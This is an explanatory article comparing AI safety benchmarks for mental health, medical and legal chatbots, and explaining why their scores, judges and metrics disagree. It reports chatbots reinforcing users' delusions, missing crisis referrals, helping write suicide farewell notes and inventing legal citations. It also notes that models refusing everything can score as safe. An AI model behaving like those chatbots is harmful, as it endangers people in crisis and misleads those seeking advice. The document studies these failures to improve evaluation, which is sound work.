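# Competing AI safety benchmarks in mental health, medicine and law, and how they might be consolidated

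## What a safety benchmark consists of and how two can be incompatible

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test situations with a scoring method, which researchers use to measure how often an AI system behaves harmfully or fails to prevent harm. The systems here are mostly chatbots and other products that run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write replies. People consult them about suicidal thoughts, symptoms and legal disputes, and many groups have built benchmarks to test how safely they respond. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 and found that benchmarks often use the same label, such as "safety score", but differ in who or what judges the responses, how results are added up and what counts as success. Two benchmarks of the same kind of safety are incompatible when nobody can convert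 the results of one into those of the other, or rank systems across the two.

### What safety means in each field

In mental health, many tests examine how a chatbot responds to someone in crisis, especially someone considering suicide or self-harm. General safety tests often treat a refusal as the safe outcome, but a person in crisis needs an answer. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on such conversations. In 35.3% of the cases where a model fully recognized the crisis, it still missed at least one step towards help that clinicians had specified, such as naming the right crisis service. A refusal test would have found no fault in these cases, because the model had refused nothing and said nothing harmful.

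Chatbots may also reinforce delusions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a simulated user who expresses conspiracy theories, grandiose ideas or signs of psychosis over 20 turns. It grades each of the chatbot's replies for flattery, escalation, pushback and referral to help.

Medical safety covers harmful advice (errors of commission) and missing advice (errors of omission). *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses a test built from real electronic consultations between physicians and specialists. The worst system's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors across systems. An imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, scored for comparison, could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. A test that counted only bad advice would have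 given that adviser a perfect score. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the two harms separately. All six models had average omission scores between 0.79 and 2.28, while four of them scored below 0.5 for commission.

The characteristic failure in legal work is the invented citation. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. A filing can also cite a real source and still get the law wrong. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues for testing whether the source supports the claim, in the right jurisdiction and at the right date.

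### Test situations and the system tested

Every benchmark starts with situations, which builders produce in different ways. The clinicians who worked with Rein and colleagues wrote the user's lines in advance, and those lines stay the same whatever the chatbot replies. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second language model to play the user for up to 30 turns, following one of 100 character descriptions. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates teenagers, but also copies a conversation at a chosen point and continues each copy with a different reaction from the teenager. When the teenager pushed back against a limit the chatbot had set, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, an effect that a fixed script would miss.

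Benchmarks also differ in scope. Belli and colleagues restricted their test to suicide risk, whereas *K-Bench* (2026) assesses whether a chatbot can hold a safe and competent conversation as a whole.

Benchmarks can also differ in which version of a system they test. Most researchers use the developer interface, or API, which lets a program send text to the model and collect the reply. The public mostly uses an app or website, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters, memory and pop-up warnings. Belli and colleagues test only through the API and do not score pop-ups or handovers to human staff.

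Testing a model through the chat window rather than the API can change the result. Kirgis and colleagues put the same scenarios to two older ChatGPT models by both routes, and GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often in the chat window than through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the model behaved worse in the chat window. Behaviour through the same API address also reversed between tests two months apart. The effect looks milder for ordinary health questions. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found clear differences between the two routes in length, readability and formatting, but smaller ones in clinical content. Instructions can also change the result. Across 18 chatbots, Mock and colleagues measured a failure rate of 43.3% by default and 24.9% when they told the model that the user was a teenager and that safety came first.

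### Rubric and judge

A rubric is the set of written criteria for scoring a response. Rein and colleagues gave each conversation its own list of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 20. Belli and colleagues apply one rubric to every conversation, with five dimensions such as "Confirms Risk" and "Guides to Human Care". Their judge answers up to 35 questions, starting with the worst failures in each dimension, and leaves that dimension as soon as it finds a failure. Rubrics also change between versions of the same test. The earlier *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) used "missed opportunity" and "actively damaging" as its two unfavourable ratings, while the 2026 version uses "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and "high potential for harm".

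A judge, either a human expert or another AI model, applies the rubric. AI judges are fast and cheap, but *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) found that some grade more strictly than others. After newer AI judges replaced the retired ones in one mental health test, the same responses got lower marks on nearly every metric.

Researchers usually check inter-rater reliability, which is how closely different judges agree on the same responses. Raw agreement overstates reliability because judges sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two judges each pass 90% of responses. If they chose which ones to pass at random, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, the kappa statistic is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For numerical marks, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is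 roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between responses rather than from differences between judges.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Belli et al., 2026), the validation study for VERA-MH, measured agreement among clinicians, between clinicians and the AI judge, and among AI judges. All three figures were about 0.77 or 0.78 after correction for chance. Rein and colleagues found a kappa of 0.64 between clinicians grading final replies. When the clinicians labeled the same conversations turn by turn, agreement fell to about 0.03, practically chance, and the researchers withdrew that analysis. High reliability shows that judges interpret a rubric the same way, but not that the rubric measures the right things, so two highly reliable tests can still contradict each other.

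### Metric, aggregation rule and threshold

The metric is the quantity a benchmark reports, and metrics with the same or similar names can measure different things. Solanke lists three benchmarks with a "safety score": one for strictly withholding forbidden information, one for safety for a particular user, and one for weighted medical safety. "Refusal rate" may measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, where high is good, while "over-refusal rate" measures how often it refuses harmless ones, where high is bad.

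Law offers a clearer example. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) checked the statutes cited in 400 AI answers to questions about Ukrainian law against a database of citations from court decisions. With a sparse version of the database, 15–21% of citations appeared to be invented, but with a much fuller version the figure for the same answers fell to 0.1–1.1%, and the systems ranked first and third of the four swapped places. All 54 citations that had failed the first check named real provisions. Even the fuller database shows only that a provision exists, not that it is relevant or still in force. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) addresses the same concern by testing whether models can recall and verify US case citations without looking anything up, but it reports a "Misleading Answer Rate", which cannot be converted into Ovcharov's percentage.

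An aggregation rule combines many item scores into one result. In an invented example, a benchmark uses ten criteria to score replies to a suicidal user. Chatbot A meets nine but omits the crisis referral, while Chatbot B meets seven, including the referral.

| Aggregation rule | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten equal criteria | 90% | 70% | A |
| Referral counts five times as much as any other criterion | 64% | 79% | B |
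| A missed referral scores zero | 0% | 70% | B |
| All ten criteria must pass | Fail | Fail | Neither |

The replies are the same in every row. When the criteria are weighted, first place changes once the referral counts more than three times as much as another criterion, so the ranking depends on a clinical opinion about how bad a missed referral is.

Real tests show gaps of this kind. In Rein and colleagues' benchmark, the median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria but satisfied every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations. They also count a criterion as met only if the chatbot's final reply meets it; counting those met at any point in the conversation would have passed another 13.5% of criteria. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) rates a whole conversation "red" if it contains a single harmful reply. "Green" means only that the judge spotted no harm,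 so a chatbot could earn it without offering adequate support. Belli and colleagues publish a grid of 20 numbers instead of a single one, which they admit makes models harder to compare.

The last component is the threshold, the score above which a system counts as acceptable. Its effect depends on how the rubric defines a bad answer. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), which tested models that are now old, reviewers rated 21–43% of each chatbot's answers "problematic" but only 5–13% "unsafe". A clinic that tolerates up to 15% bad answers would accept all of those chatbots if "bad" means "unsafe" and none if it means "problematic".

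### Comparing whole rankings

Two tests that use different scales might still put systems in the same order. Rank correlation measures how well the orders agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same). The usual version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) for n systems without ties, where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. If two tests of four chatbots disagree only about which of the top two is better, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.8.

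Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, calculated this measure of rank agreement for seven systems on nine mostly general benchmarks, sending identical questions through the API and the consumer app. The average was 0.52. It was 0.11 on a test where all the scores lay between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on one where they ranged from about 12% to 63%. A low figure may therefore mean only that the systems are too close to separate, which is common once a benchmark is saturated, with most leading systems scoring near the maximum. A high figure shows only that the systems rank in a similar order. A strict test and a lenient one can produce the same ranking even if one fails every system and the other passes them all.

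### Four degrees of consolidation

Consolidation means making results more comparable, and a field can stop at any of four points. The weakest is a shared result format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 2,273 benchmarks, found 31 reporting formats and created a common file layout for all of them. In one of its examples, a model scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because two groups ran the test with different software. The layout has room for such details but does not require them, so the database could list both 90% and 0% for Chatbot A, perhaps without explaining the difference.

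Shared disclosure, in which every group keeps its own test but agrees to publish the same facts about it, would supply the explanation. Wang and colleagues want reports to state whether the score came from the API or the app, and Solanke would add the judge, the aggregation rule and the exact meaning of each metric. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

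Groups that share metric definitions agree on what a word such as "empathy" or "safety" means and how to score it, but still use their own test situations. Sprigler and colleagues sorted the metrics of three mental health benchmarks into 17 common ones, of which only empathy appeared in all three. They attribute most of the disagreement between the tests to differing definitions, so this degree of consolidation seems worthwhile, although scores can still differ if one group's test conversations are harder.

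The strongest degree is one common test, with the same situations, rubric, judge and aggregation rule for everyone. Even then, some choices would remain, such as whether to give every model the same prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends identical scoring in every comparison but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best.

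A single test isn't obviously the right goal, though. The median model in the study by Rein and colleagues passed 94.5% of the criteria on avoiding harmful content and 46.0% of those on calming a crisis. Separate tests of these two abilities could rank systems differently and both be right. A school choosing a chatbot for teenagers and a hospital choosing a tool for its doctors need different evidence, so separate tests serve them better than an average of the two. By contrast, the two hallucination rates that Ovcharov got from the same answers differed only because of the number of court decisions in the database, not because the tests had different purposes.

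## How mental health came to have so many safety tests

Between 25 August and the end of September 2026, four groups published tests of how chatbots respond to people with mental health problems. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) came first. Six days later Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, released results from thousands of simulated conversations. *K-Bench* followed in September, as did MentalHealthBench, a test by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The four tests use different situations and scoring methods, so their results are not directly comparable.

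Groups develop most mental health safety tests in much the same way. They name a gap in the existing tests, recruit their own clinicians, write their own scenarios and rubric, and publish scores. Another group then names a gap in the new test and develops its own.

Nobody has a reliable count of the tests. The figure of 60 that some web pages give for mental health misreports a count of "at least 60" frameworks, which included frameworks for regulating AI as well as for evaluating it. The number of mental health tests among them could be far lower.

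### How one test leads to the next

Many medical tests for language models use multiple-choice or factual questions, which don't show how a chatbot would answer a worried person in its own words. *CounselBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tests this with questions from real patients. According to *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?*, an article from the University of Southern California's engineering school, the team took 100 questions from a public forum where licensed therapists reply to anonymous users. Three language models answered each question, and the team added the therapist's reply that had won the most votes on the forum, for a total of 400 responses. A hundred mental health professionals then produced 2,000 evaluations, five per response, on six criteria that included empathy and specificity.

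*Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?*, another ICLR paper, criticizes existing benchmarks for testing short exchanges, such as a single reply to a forum question, when therapy is a long conversation. It also objects that they use synthetic or poorly validated data and rarely follow the structure of a therapy session. In *MindEval*, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) at the health technology company Sword Health complained that few tests captured the complexity of real therapy, and they built a test that runs for many turns.

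MindEval uses three language models. One plays a patient with a detailed profile and backstory, and the model under test plays the therapist. A third model then scores the whole conversation on five criteria, which Sword Health (2025) took from the American Psychological Association's guidelines for supervising clinicians. All 12 models that Pombal and colleagues tested averaged below 4 out of 6. They did worse in longer conversations and with patients who had severe symptoms. Larger models and models with stronger reasoning were not reliably better.

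This solved the problem of single replies, but it relied on a synthetic patient, and the ICLR paper had objected to synthetic data. *K-Bench* also used synthetic patients, but compared the resulting conversations with real ones between people and AI. As far as its developers know, it was the first mental health benchmark to do so.

They also compared the size and scope of their test with those of earlier ones. VERA-MH covered suicide risk in three models. SIM-VAIL, from Weilnhammer and colleagues' *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), covered nine chatbots in ten-turn conversations. K-Bench uses conversations of up to 20 turns and adds self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, including cases where several risks occur together. In SIM-VAIL, risk tended to build up over several turns instead of appearing suddenly, so a test that stops after ten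 turns may miss some of it.

Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT behaved differently in the chat window than through the API. They criticized earlier benchmark builders for relying on automated API testing, which they described as the universal method, and argued that it cannot show how chatbots affect people in the real world.

Other builders simply assert that a gap exists. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most evaluations concentrate on emergencies and measure success with broad, predefined criteria. VERA-MH, K-Bench and much of Transluce's evaluation do concentrate on emergencies, but CounselBench includes questions about stress at work, and MindEval simulates therapy sessions. The statement may still be true of most evaluations, but tests already existed for some of what OpenAI wanted to cover.

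*HealthBench-Psych* makes a more practical complaint, that most mental health evaluations are "bespoke academic benchmarks" that developers find hard to fit into their work. Its builders therefore searched HealthBench, OpenAI's general medical test, for conversations about mental health instead of writing new ones. They had clinicians check the selection and kept 610 conversations, then compared 20 models using AI judges from three companies. *HealthBench-Psych* comes closest to being an exception to the cycle because it reuses an existing test's situations and criteria, though it still added another leaderboard to the field.

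Progress in the models also creates gaps for new tests to fill. The leading models scored so closely on HealthBench-Psych that the differences between them could have been due to chance, and K-Bench found that current models can do remarkably well in high-risk conversations. To tell such models apart, test builders need harder or less obvious cases, such as the requests for fiction about suicide in Transluce's evaluation.

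Once builders have settled on a gap, they recruit clinicians. More than 30 clinical experts worked with Transluce and more than 80 with OpenAI. Clinicians rate particular replies against particular criteria, so little of their work carries over to other tests. CounselBench's professionals rated ChatGPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, and anyone who wants comparable ratings of a current model has to recruit professionals again. AI judges avoid most of the expense of new ratings, but builders still need clinicians to check the judges.

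The table compares six of the tests.

| Test | Maker | Date | The user's side | Judge and form of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CounselBench* | University of Southern California team | 2026 (conference) | Real questions from a forum | 100 professionals; ratings on six criteria |
| MindEval | Sword Health | Late 2025 | AI patient | AI judge; five criteria, marks out of 6 |
| SIM-VAIL | Weilnhammer and colleagues | 2026 | AI user with a psychiatric vulnerability | AI judge; 13 kinds of risk, scored turn by turn |
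| *HealthBench-Psych* | Researchers who publish their code through MindBench.ai, a platform for mental health evaluations | August 2026 | 610 existing conversations | Three AI judges; physicians' criteria |
| Mental Health Evaluation | Transluce | August 2026 | 157 AI users | AI judges; how often each of 14 behaviours occurs |
| MentalHealthBench | OpenAI | September 2026 | 1,215 synthetic conversations | 5,262 weighted criteria |

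The same chatbot could score 3.8 out of 6 for therapy skills and reinforce delusions 10% of the time, and neither figure would help a reader predict the other.

A new test doesn't always respond to the one released just before it. A group that published in September 2026 had probably designed its test long before others published in late August. Several groups can therefore notice similar faults in the older tests and spend months fixing them separately.

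### Transluce's evaluation

Transluce generated more than 50,000 conversations, compared with 810 in SIM-VAIL. It simulated 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and designed many of them as difficult edge cases. These users talked to 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The conversations contain over a million messages from users and models, or about 20 per conversation. If Transluce spread the conversations evenly, each variant had about 650, or roughly four with each user.

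Simulating users keeps real people in crisis out of the experiment and makes it possible to compare chatbots. No two real users have the same conversation, so a difference between two chatbots in everyday use may come from differences between the people who chose them. Transluce could test every model with the same 157 simulated users and repeat the test when a new model came out.

AI judges then looked for 14 behaviours in the chatbots' replies. The clinical experts, who came from organizations such as the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School and Crisis Text Line, helped define and validate these behaviours. Seven have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the other seven are more exploratory ones that Transluce identified during the work. Transluce checked the simulated users and the judges using human labels, automated diagnostics and anonymized data from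 OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations.

The main result is a large drop in how often models reinforced delusions or mania, from 69–82% of the simulated conversations for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 to about 2–36% for the newest models. The newest models still vary widely, so a user's risk depends a good deal on which one they choose. Transluce also found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and these models more often helped users reach human support.

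Many of the remaining problems arise when a user presents the matter as a practical task. Recent models will still help with a story about suicide when details suggest the story is about the user, and in a few cases they helped write farewell notes. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study* (2026) that models "aren't great at detecting" distress in such requests. It is still unclear how serious this is. Transluce itself calls creative writing a grey area, and a chatbot that refused every story about suicide would fail novelists and people who write about their own recovery.

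Many of the simulated users are edge cases, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users meet such behaviour. The comparison with older models is also limited, because developers had already removed those models from their consumer apps and Transluce could test them only through the API. They may have behaved differently in the apps, with other safeguards around them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how newer models differ between the API and the app. The apps were not generally safer, apart from the banners that point users to crisis resources. This doesn't contradict the large gap that Kirgis and colleagues found for GPT-4o, because they tested that older model while it was still available in the app.

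Transluce depended on the companies it was assessing both for this access and for the data on real use. It published a template of the legal agreements it had signed and a disclosure that follows AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators. It also released the transcripts, the judges' results, the user profiles and the rubrics, so another group could add a model to this evaluation without inventing new users or criteria.

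### MentalHealthBench

OpenAI released MentalHealthBench on 23 September 2026. The company says that people bring many kinds of problem to chatbots, from everyday stress and difficult relationships to worries about someone they care for, and that tests of emergencies leave most of these out. *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a brief that the Chinese news site DoNews generated automatically, gives the fullest description of the benchmark, but its figures deserve some caution. It lists 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, covering non-acute, high-risk and emergency situations and four types of user, including teenagers, adults and carers. Licensed clinicians from 22 countries took part.

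The rubric contains 5,262 weighted criteria. If each criterion belongs to a single conversation, there are a little over four per conversation, while Rein and colleagues used between 6 and 20. A short list written for one situation can be very specific. A good reply to someone caring for a depressed parent has little in common with a good reply to a teenager planning self-harm, and one rubric for both would have to be vague. But scores from different conversations then measure different things, and the total depends on how many of each kind the builders included. A chatbot that handles everyday stress well and emergencies badly could score well overall if most of the conversations were about everyday stress.

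Testing in many languages is harder than testing only in English, because crisis services and the words people use for distress differ between countries. This is a good reason to involve clinicians from many places. It also means that an average over 19 languages can hide a poor result in one of them.

OpenAI calls the benchmark open and presents it as a shared resource. Other developers can use it, and outsiders can check the company's results. However, OpenAI, which has more than a billion weekly users, selected the situations and criteria by which people may judge its own product. Involving more than 80 outside experts makes bias less likely, but OpenAI made the final choice of what to include.

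MentalHealthBench has not replaced OpenAI's other tests either. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the company's October safety report on two of its models, has separate sections on HealthBench, MentalHealthBench and mental health benchmarks with adversarial simulated users. There is a reasonable case for using more than one test, since fixed conversations make comparison easy and simulated users can put a chatbot under pressure. But if one company needs this many tests, dozens of developers are unlikely to settle on a single one unprompted.

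### Why builders keep starting afresh

Product teams explain most openly why they build their own tests. Sword Health writes that it could train helpful models but could not tell whether to trust them to provide safe and effective care. It found the available tests inadequate and feared that using them would lead its engineers to pursue the wrong goals. The worry makes sense because engineers who use a test during development adjust the model to raise its score. If the test only checks that a chatbot never encourages suicide, they may end up with a cautious chatbot that is useless as a therapist.

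OpenAI had a similar need in 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and announced that it was working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) then compared the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an October update that more than 170 mental health experts had worked on. Responses that fell short of the company's "desired behavior" dropped by 65–80%. OpenAI had set this standard itself, so the figure shows that the update moved the model in the direction the company wanted. A rival that reported an 80% drop against its own standard might have improved its model more or less than OpenAI did.

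A new test is also good publicity. In a December 2025 press release, Sword Health called MindEval "the industry's first benchmark" for realistic, multi-turn mental health conversations. Spring Health, which launched VERA-MH, called it the first open-source benchmark for emotionally difficult situations and promised that it would "set a new industry standard". VERA-MH also uses multi-turn conversations, so both claims to be first can be true only if they are read very narrowly. Either company could have adopted the other's test, but doing so would have promoted a competitor.

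Nonprofits and academic groups compete for attention in much the same way. Transluce describes its work as the most expansive independent evaluation to date, and within weeks K-Bench's builders claimed the most extensive comparison of high-risk conversations. News outlets also reward new results, and an editor would be less interested in a rerun of last year's test. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research, shared exclusively with Time magazine, showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help.

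Academic publishing favours novelty too. ICLR accepted both CounselBench and the paper on realistic therapy conversations, and *Nature Medicine* published SIM-VAIL. Running CounselBench again on this year's models would give readers more current information than many new tests do, but it would make a less original paper. Publication records show that new tests earn academic credit, though they can't prove that anyone built a test for this reason. The papers themselves also put a lot of weight on being first.

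Lawsuits may be another influence. Futurism reports that OpenAI and Google are both fighting cases, some of them over deaths, in which chatbots allegedly reinforced delusional or suicidal beliefs. Such cases give a company a reason to show that it takes testing seriously. It may also prefer a test it designed to one that an outsider could use against it. This evidence is only circumstantial, because it suggests a motive but doesn't link any particular test to a lawsuit.

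The connection with the incidents themselves is easier to document. The ICLR paper on realistic therapy conversations begins with reports of chatbots that encouraged self-harm, and Transluce compares current models with older ones that people have linked to cases of suicide and psychosis. Researchers also use such cases to build tests. Futurism describes a study in which psychologists and psychiatrists at the City University of New York and King's College London created a simulated user from published case studies and took advice from psychiatrists who had treated people after AI-related crises.

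These pressures matter more because chatbot makers don't have to pass any particular test. Each developer can choose which tests to run and which results to publish, and each research group can hope that its own test will become the standard. Developers can still settle on a common test voluntarily, and they will sometimes adopt a competitor's if the licence is open. HealthBench, which OpenAI built, now appears in safety and technical reports from Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. However, HealthBench covers all of medicine, and its overall score doesn't show how a model handles mental health. *HealthBench-Psych* gives that as a reason for creating another benchmark.

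## How far the tests disagree and what causes it

Having many tests would matter less if they all rated the same chatbots as safe. Few researchers have checked whether they do, because it means running the same systems through several tests. In mental health, CARE-MH comes closest to a direct comparison. Sprigler and colleagues re-ran three benchmarks of counselling replies with the same software, and the rankings agree well on which models are weak but less well on which is best.

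### Three counselling benchmarks in one pipeline

The team took test questions from three benchmarks, with 100 from CounselBench, 1,000 from MentalBench and 200 from MentalChat16K. (Another group has published a different MentalBench, about psychiatric diagnosis.) The software sends each question to the model under test, then gives the reply and the definition of a metric to a judge model and turns the judge's answer into a number. It also records the prompts, model versions and settings, so researchers can change one of these and keep the rest the same.

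Sprigler and colleagues first tried to reproduce the published results. For CounselBench, most scores came within 0.05 of the originals. MentalBench also gave nearly identical results when the original judge, GPT-4o, scored the original models. But three open models, versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, behaved differently than in the first study, and some scores moved by more than a point. The team asked MentalBench's developers where they had obtained these models and got no reply.

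MentalChat16K was harder to reproduce because the companies behind its judge models had withdrawn them. The team replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1 and Gemini Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and rescored the same replies. Scores fell most on active listening, empathy and holistic understanding, and less on safety. A developer who compared an old published score with a new one might mistake the change of judges for a drop in the chatbot's empathy.

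The team then had each benchmark's own set of judges evaluate the same replies, and ranked the models by their overall results. On CounselBench's questions, all three sets of judges ranked three models and the human therapists in the same order, with the humans last. On MentalBench's questions, the rank correlations between the sets of judges were 0.87, 0.93 and 0.93 across nine models. On MentalChat16K's questions, they were between 0.92 and 0.98 across ten models.

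These high figures owe a lot to the weak models. All three sets of judges put the same three models in the last three places on MentalBench's questions, but they disagreed about the top four:

| Model | Rank from CounselBench's judges | Rank from MentalBench's judges | Rank from MentalChat16K's judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 1 | 1 |
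| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

CounselBench's judges ranked both GPT models above the other two, while MentalBench's judges ranked them below. The rank correlation between the two sets of judges is −0.6 across these four models, but four are too few to prove much, and their scores may have been close. Still, the two sets of judges would give the same advice to someone who only wants to avoid a bad model, but opposite advice to someone choosing between good ones.

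Tests of other abilities show a similar effect. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analysed benchmarks of economically useful work and found that a single common factor accounted for about 90% of the variation in models' scores. Adjusting for the models' release dates reduced that share by 24 percentage points. Newer models are better at most things, so almost any two tests will seem to agree when they are compared on a mix of old and new models.

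CARE-MH did not test whether the benchmarks disagree because they use different questions and conversations, which is another likely cause. Each comparison used one set of replies, so only the judges and metrics could differ. The three benchmarks had also tested largely different models. The study therefore can't show whether a model that does well on CounselBench's questions would do equally well on MentalChat16K's or in a simulated 20-turn conversation.

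### Whether the metrics or the judges are to blame

Sprigler and colleagues' conclusion that differing metric definitions cause most of the disagreement rests on two comparisons. In the first, judges from all three benchmarks scored CounselBench's replies for empathy, the one metric that the benchmarks share, and produced almost the same ranking every time. In the second, the team compared three metrics with similar aims: CounselBench's Specificity, MentalBench's Relevance and MentalChat16K's Active Listening. These rankings differed more. In the two larger sets of models, the biggest disagreement was between Specificity and Relevance for the ten models in MentalChat16K:

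| Model | Specificity rank | Relevance rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zephyr | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Samantha 1.2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Vicuna | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| ChatPsychiatrist | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Samantha 1.11 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Mixtral | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| LLaMA2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 24, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 24) / (10 × 99), or about 0.85.

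That is a fairly high correlation for two metrics that may not measure the same thing. Specificity measures whether the advice fits this particular person, and Relevance measures whether the reply addresses the question. "Try to rest, and talk to someone you trust" is relevant to almost any worried user but not specific to any. Sprigler and colleagues list specificity, relevance and active listening as separate entries among their 17 common metrics. If a chatbot is good at one of these and mediocre at another, the rankings should differ, and a shared definition would hide the difference.

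The numbers don't clearly support the conclusion either. On CounselBench's questions, the related metrics agree less well than the overall rankings (0.80 at the lowest, against 1), but only because two models that both scored 0.90 switch places on Specificity. In the two larger sets, the lowest correlation is 0.85 between the related metrics and 0.87 between the overall rankings. On MentalBench's nine models, the three related metrics agree better with each other (0.98 or higher) than the overall rankings do. Many of the changes in rank also involve models that were nearly tied. For example, the four models ranked second to fifth on Specificity scored between 0.59 and 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

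The study's last experiment suggests that the disagreement comes from the judges instead. The team wrote one definition for each metric and had several judge models apply it. For safety, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the model Samantha 1.11 an average of 4.39 out of 10, and Llama 3.3 gave it 8.86. If a clinic set a pass mark of 7, 10 of the 22 models would fail on Gemini's scores and only one would fail on Llama's.

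Sprigler and colleagues point out that the two judges broadly agree on which models are strong and which are weak. But across MentalChat16K's ten models, the rank correlation between the judges' safety scores is only 0.61, well below the 0.85 between Specificity and Relevance. The Llama judge gave eight of the ten models safety scores between 8.68 and 8.99, so its ranking of those eight means little. Scoring too lenient to separate the models can itself cause two tests to disagree.

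Medical tests have the same problem. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which agreement between judge models was about 0.04 on Krippendorff's alpha, where, as with kappa, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Each judge was nevertheless consistent with itself. *No-Harm-Jury* addresses this with a panel of judges, which produced 35 marks for each of 2,849 replies to medical questions. A panel evens out differences in strictness, but its average can still be wrong, and human clinicians don't always agree on the right mark either.

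Even with a shared definition of "safety", two scores would be comparable only if the groups also used the same judge or corrected for differences in strictness. Sprigler and colleagues recommend that builders publish the judge's version and prompt along with the test questions. This would at least let others see that the judges differ, but it won't help much once a company has withdrawn the judge.

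These findings may also not apply to crisis safety. The three benchmarks mostly measure good counselling. Only four of the 17 metrics come under safety, ethics and scope, and crisis behaviour is part of one of them. The best models also scored close to the maximum on some of these four. With Gemini as the judge, the six leading models all scored 9.99 or 10 for avoiding harmful language. Running VERA-MH, DistressBench and MentalHealthBench on the same models would be more informative, because those tests include users at risk of suicide and their builders chose very different ways to score the replies.

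### Shared names and neglected tests

Confusion over metric names extends well beyond mental health. Solanke catalogues three incompatible versions of "safety score" and found similar problems with more technical terms. Four benchmarks report "accuracy" as the share of answers that are correct, but depending on the benchmark, a correct answer may be the right label for a harmful message, a true fact or a reply that follows a rule.

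"Attack success rate" is even more confusing. It usually means how often people can trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Some benchmarks count every successful attempt, while others count repeated successes with the same trick only once. Others grade how harmful the answer is, or measure how much a defence reduces the model's vulnerability. A model with a rate of 20% on one benchmark could therefore be safer than a model with 10% on another.

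A single benchmark may also report several numbers that look like independent evidence but come from the same data. NESSiE, one of the tests in the catalogue, scores a model on withholding forbidden information, on providing permitted information, and on doing both. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first measure and fail the combined one, so a company could present the same model as very safe or as useless. Solanke did not count how many metric names in the catalogue have conflicting definitions, so the examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

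Many of the tests also seem not to have been maintained since publication. Solanke classes the code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale, along with 96 datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face. This needn't matter for a fixed list of multiple-choice questions, which anyone can still use years later. It matters more for a test scored by an AI judge, as MentalChat16K shows, because once the company withdraws the judge, somebody has to choose a replacement and check how the scores change.

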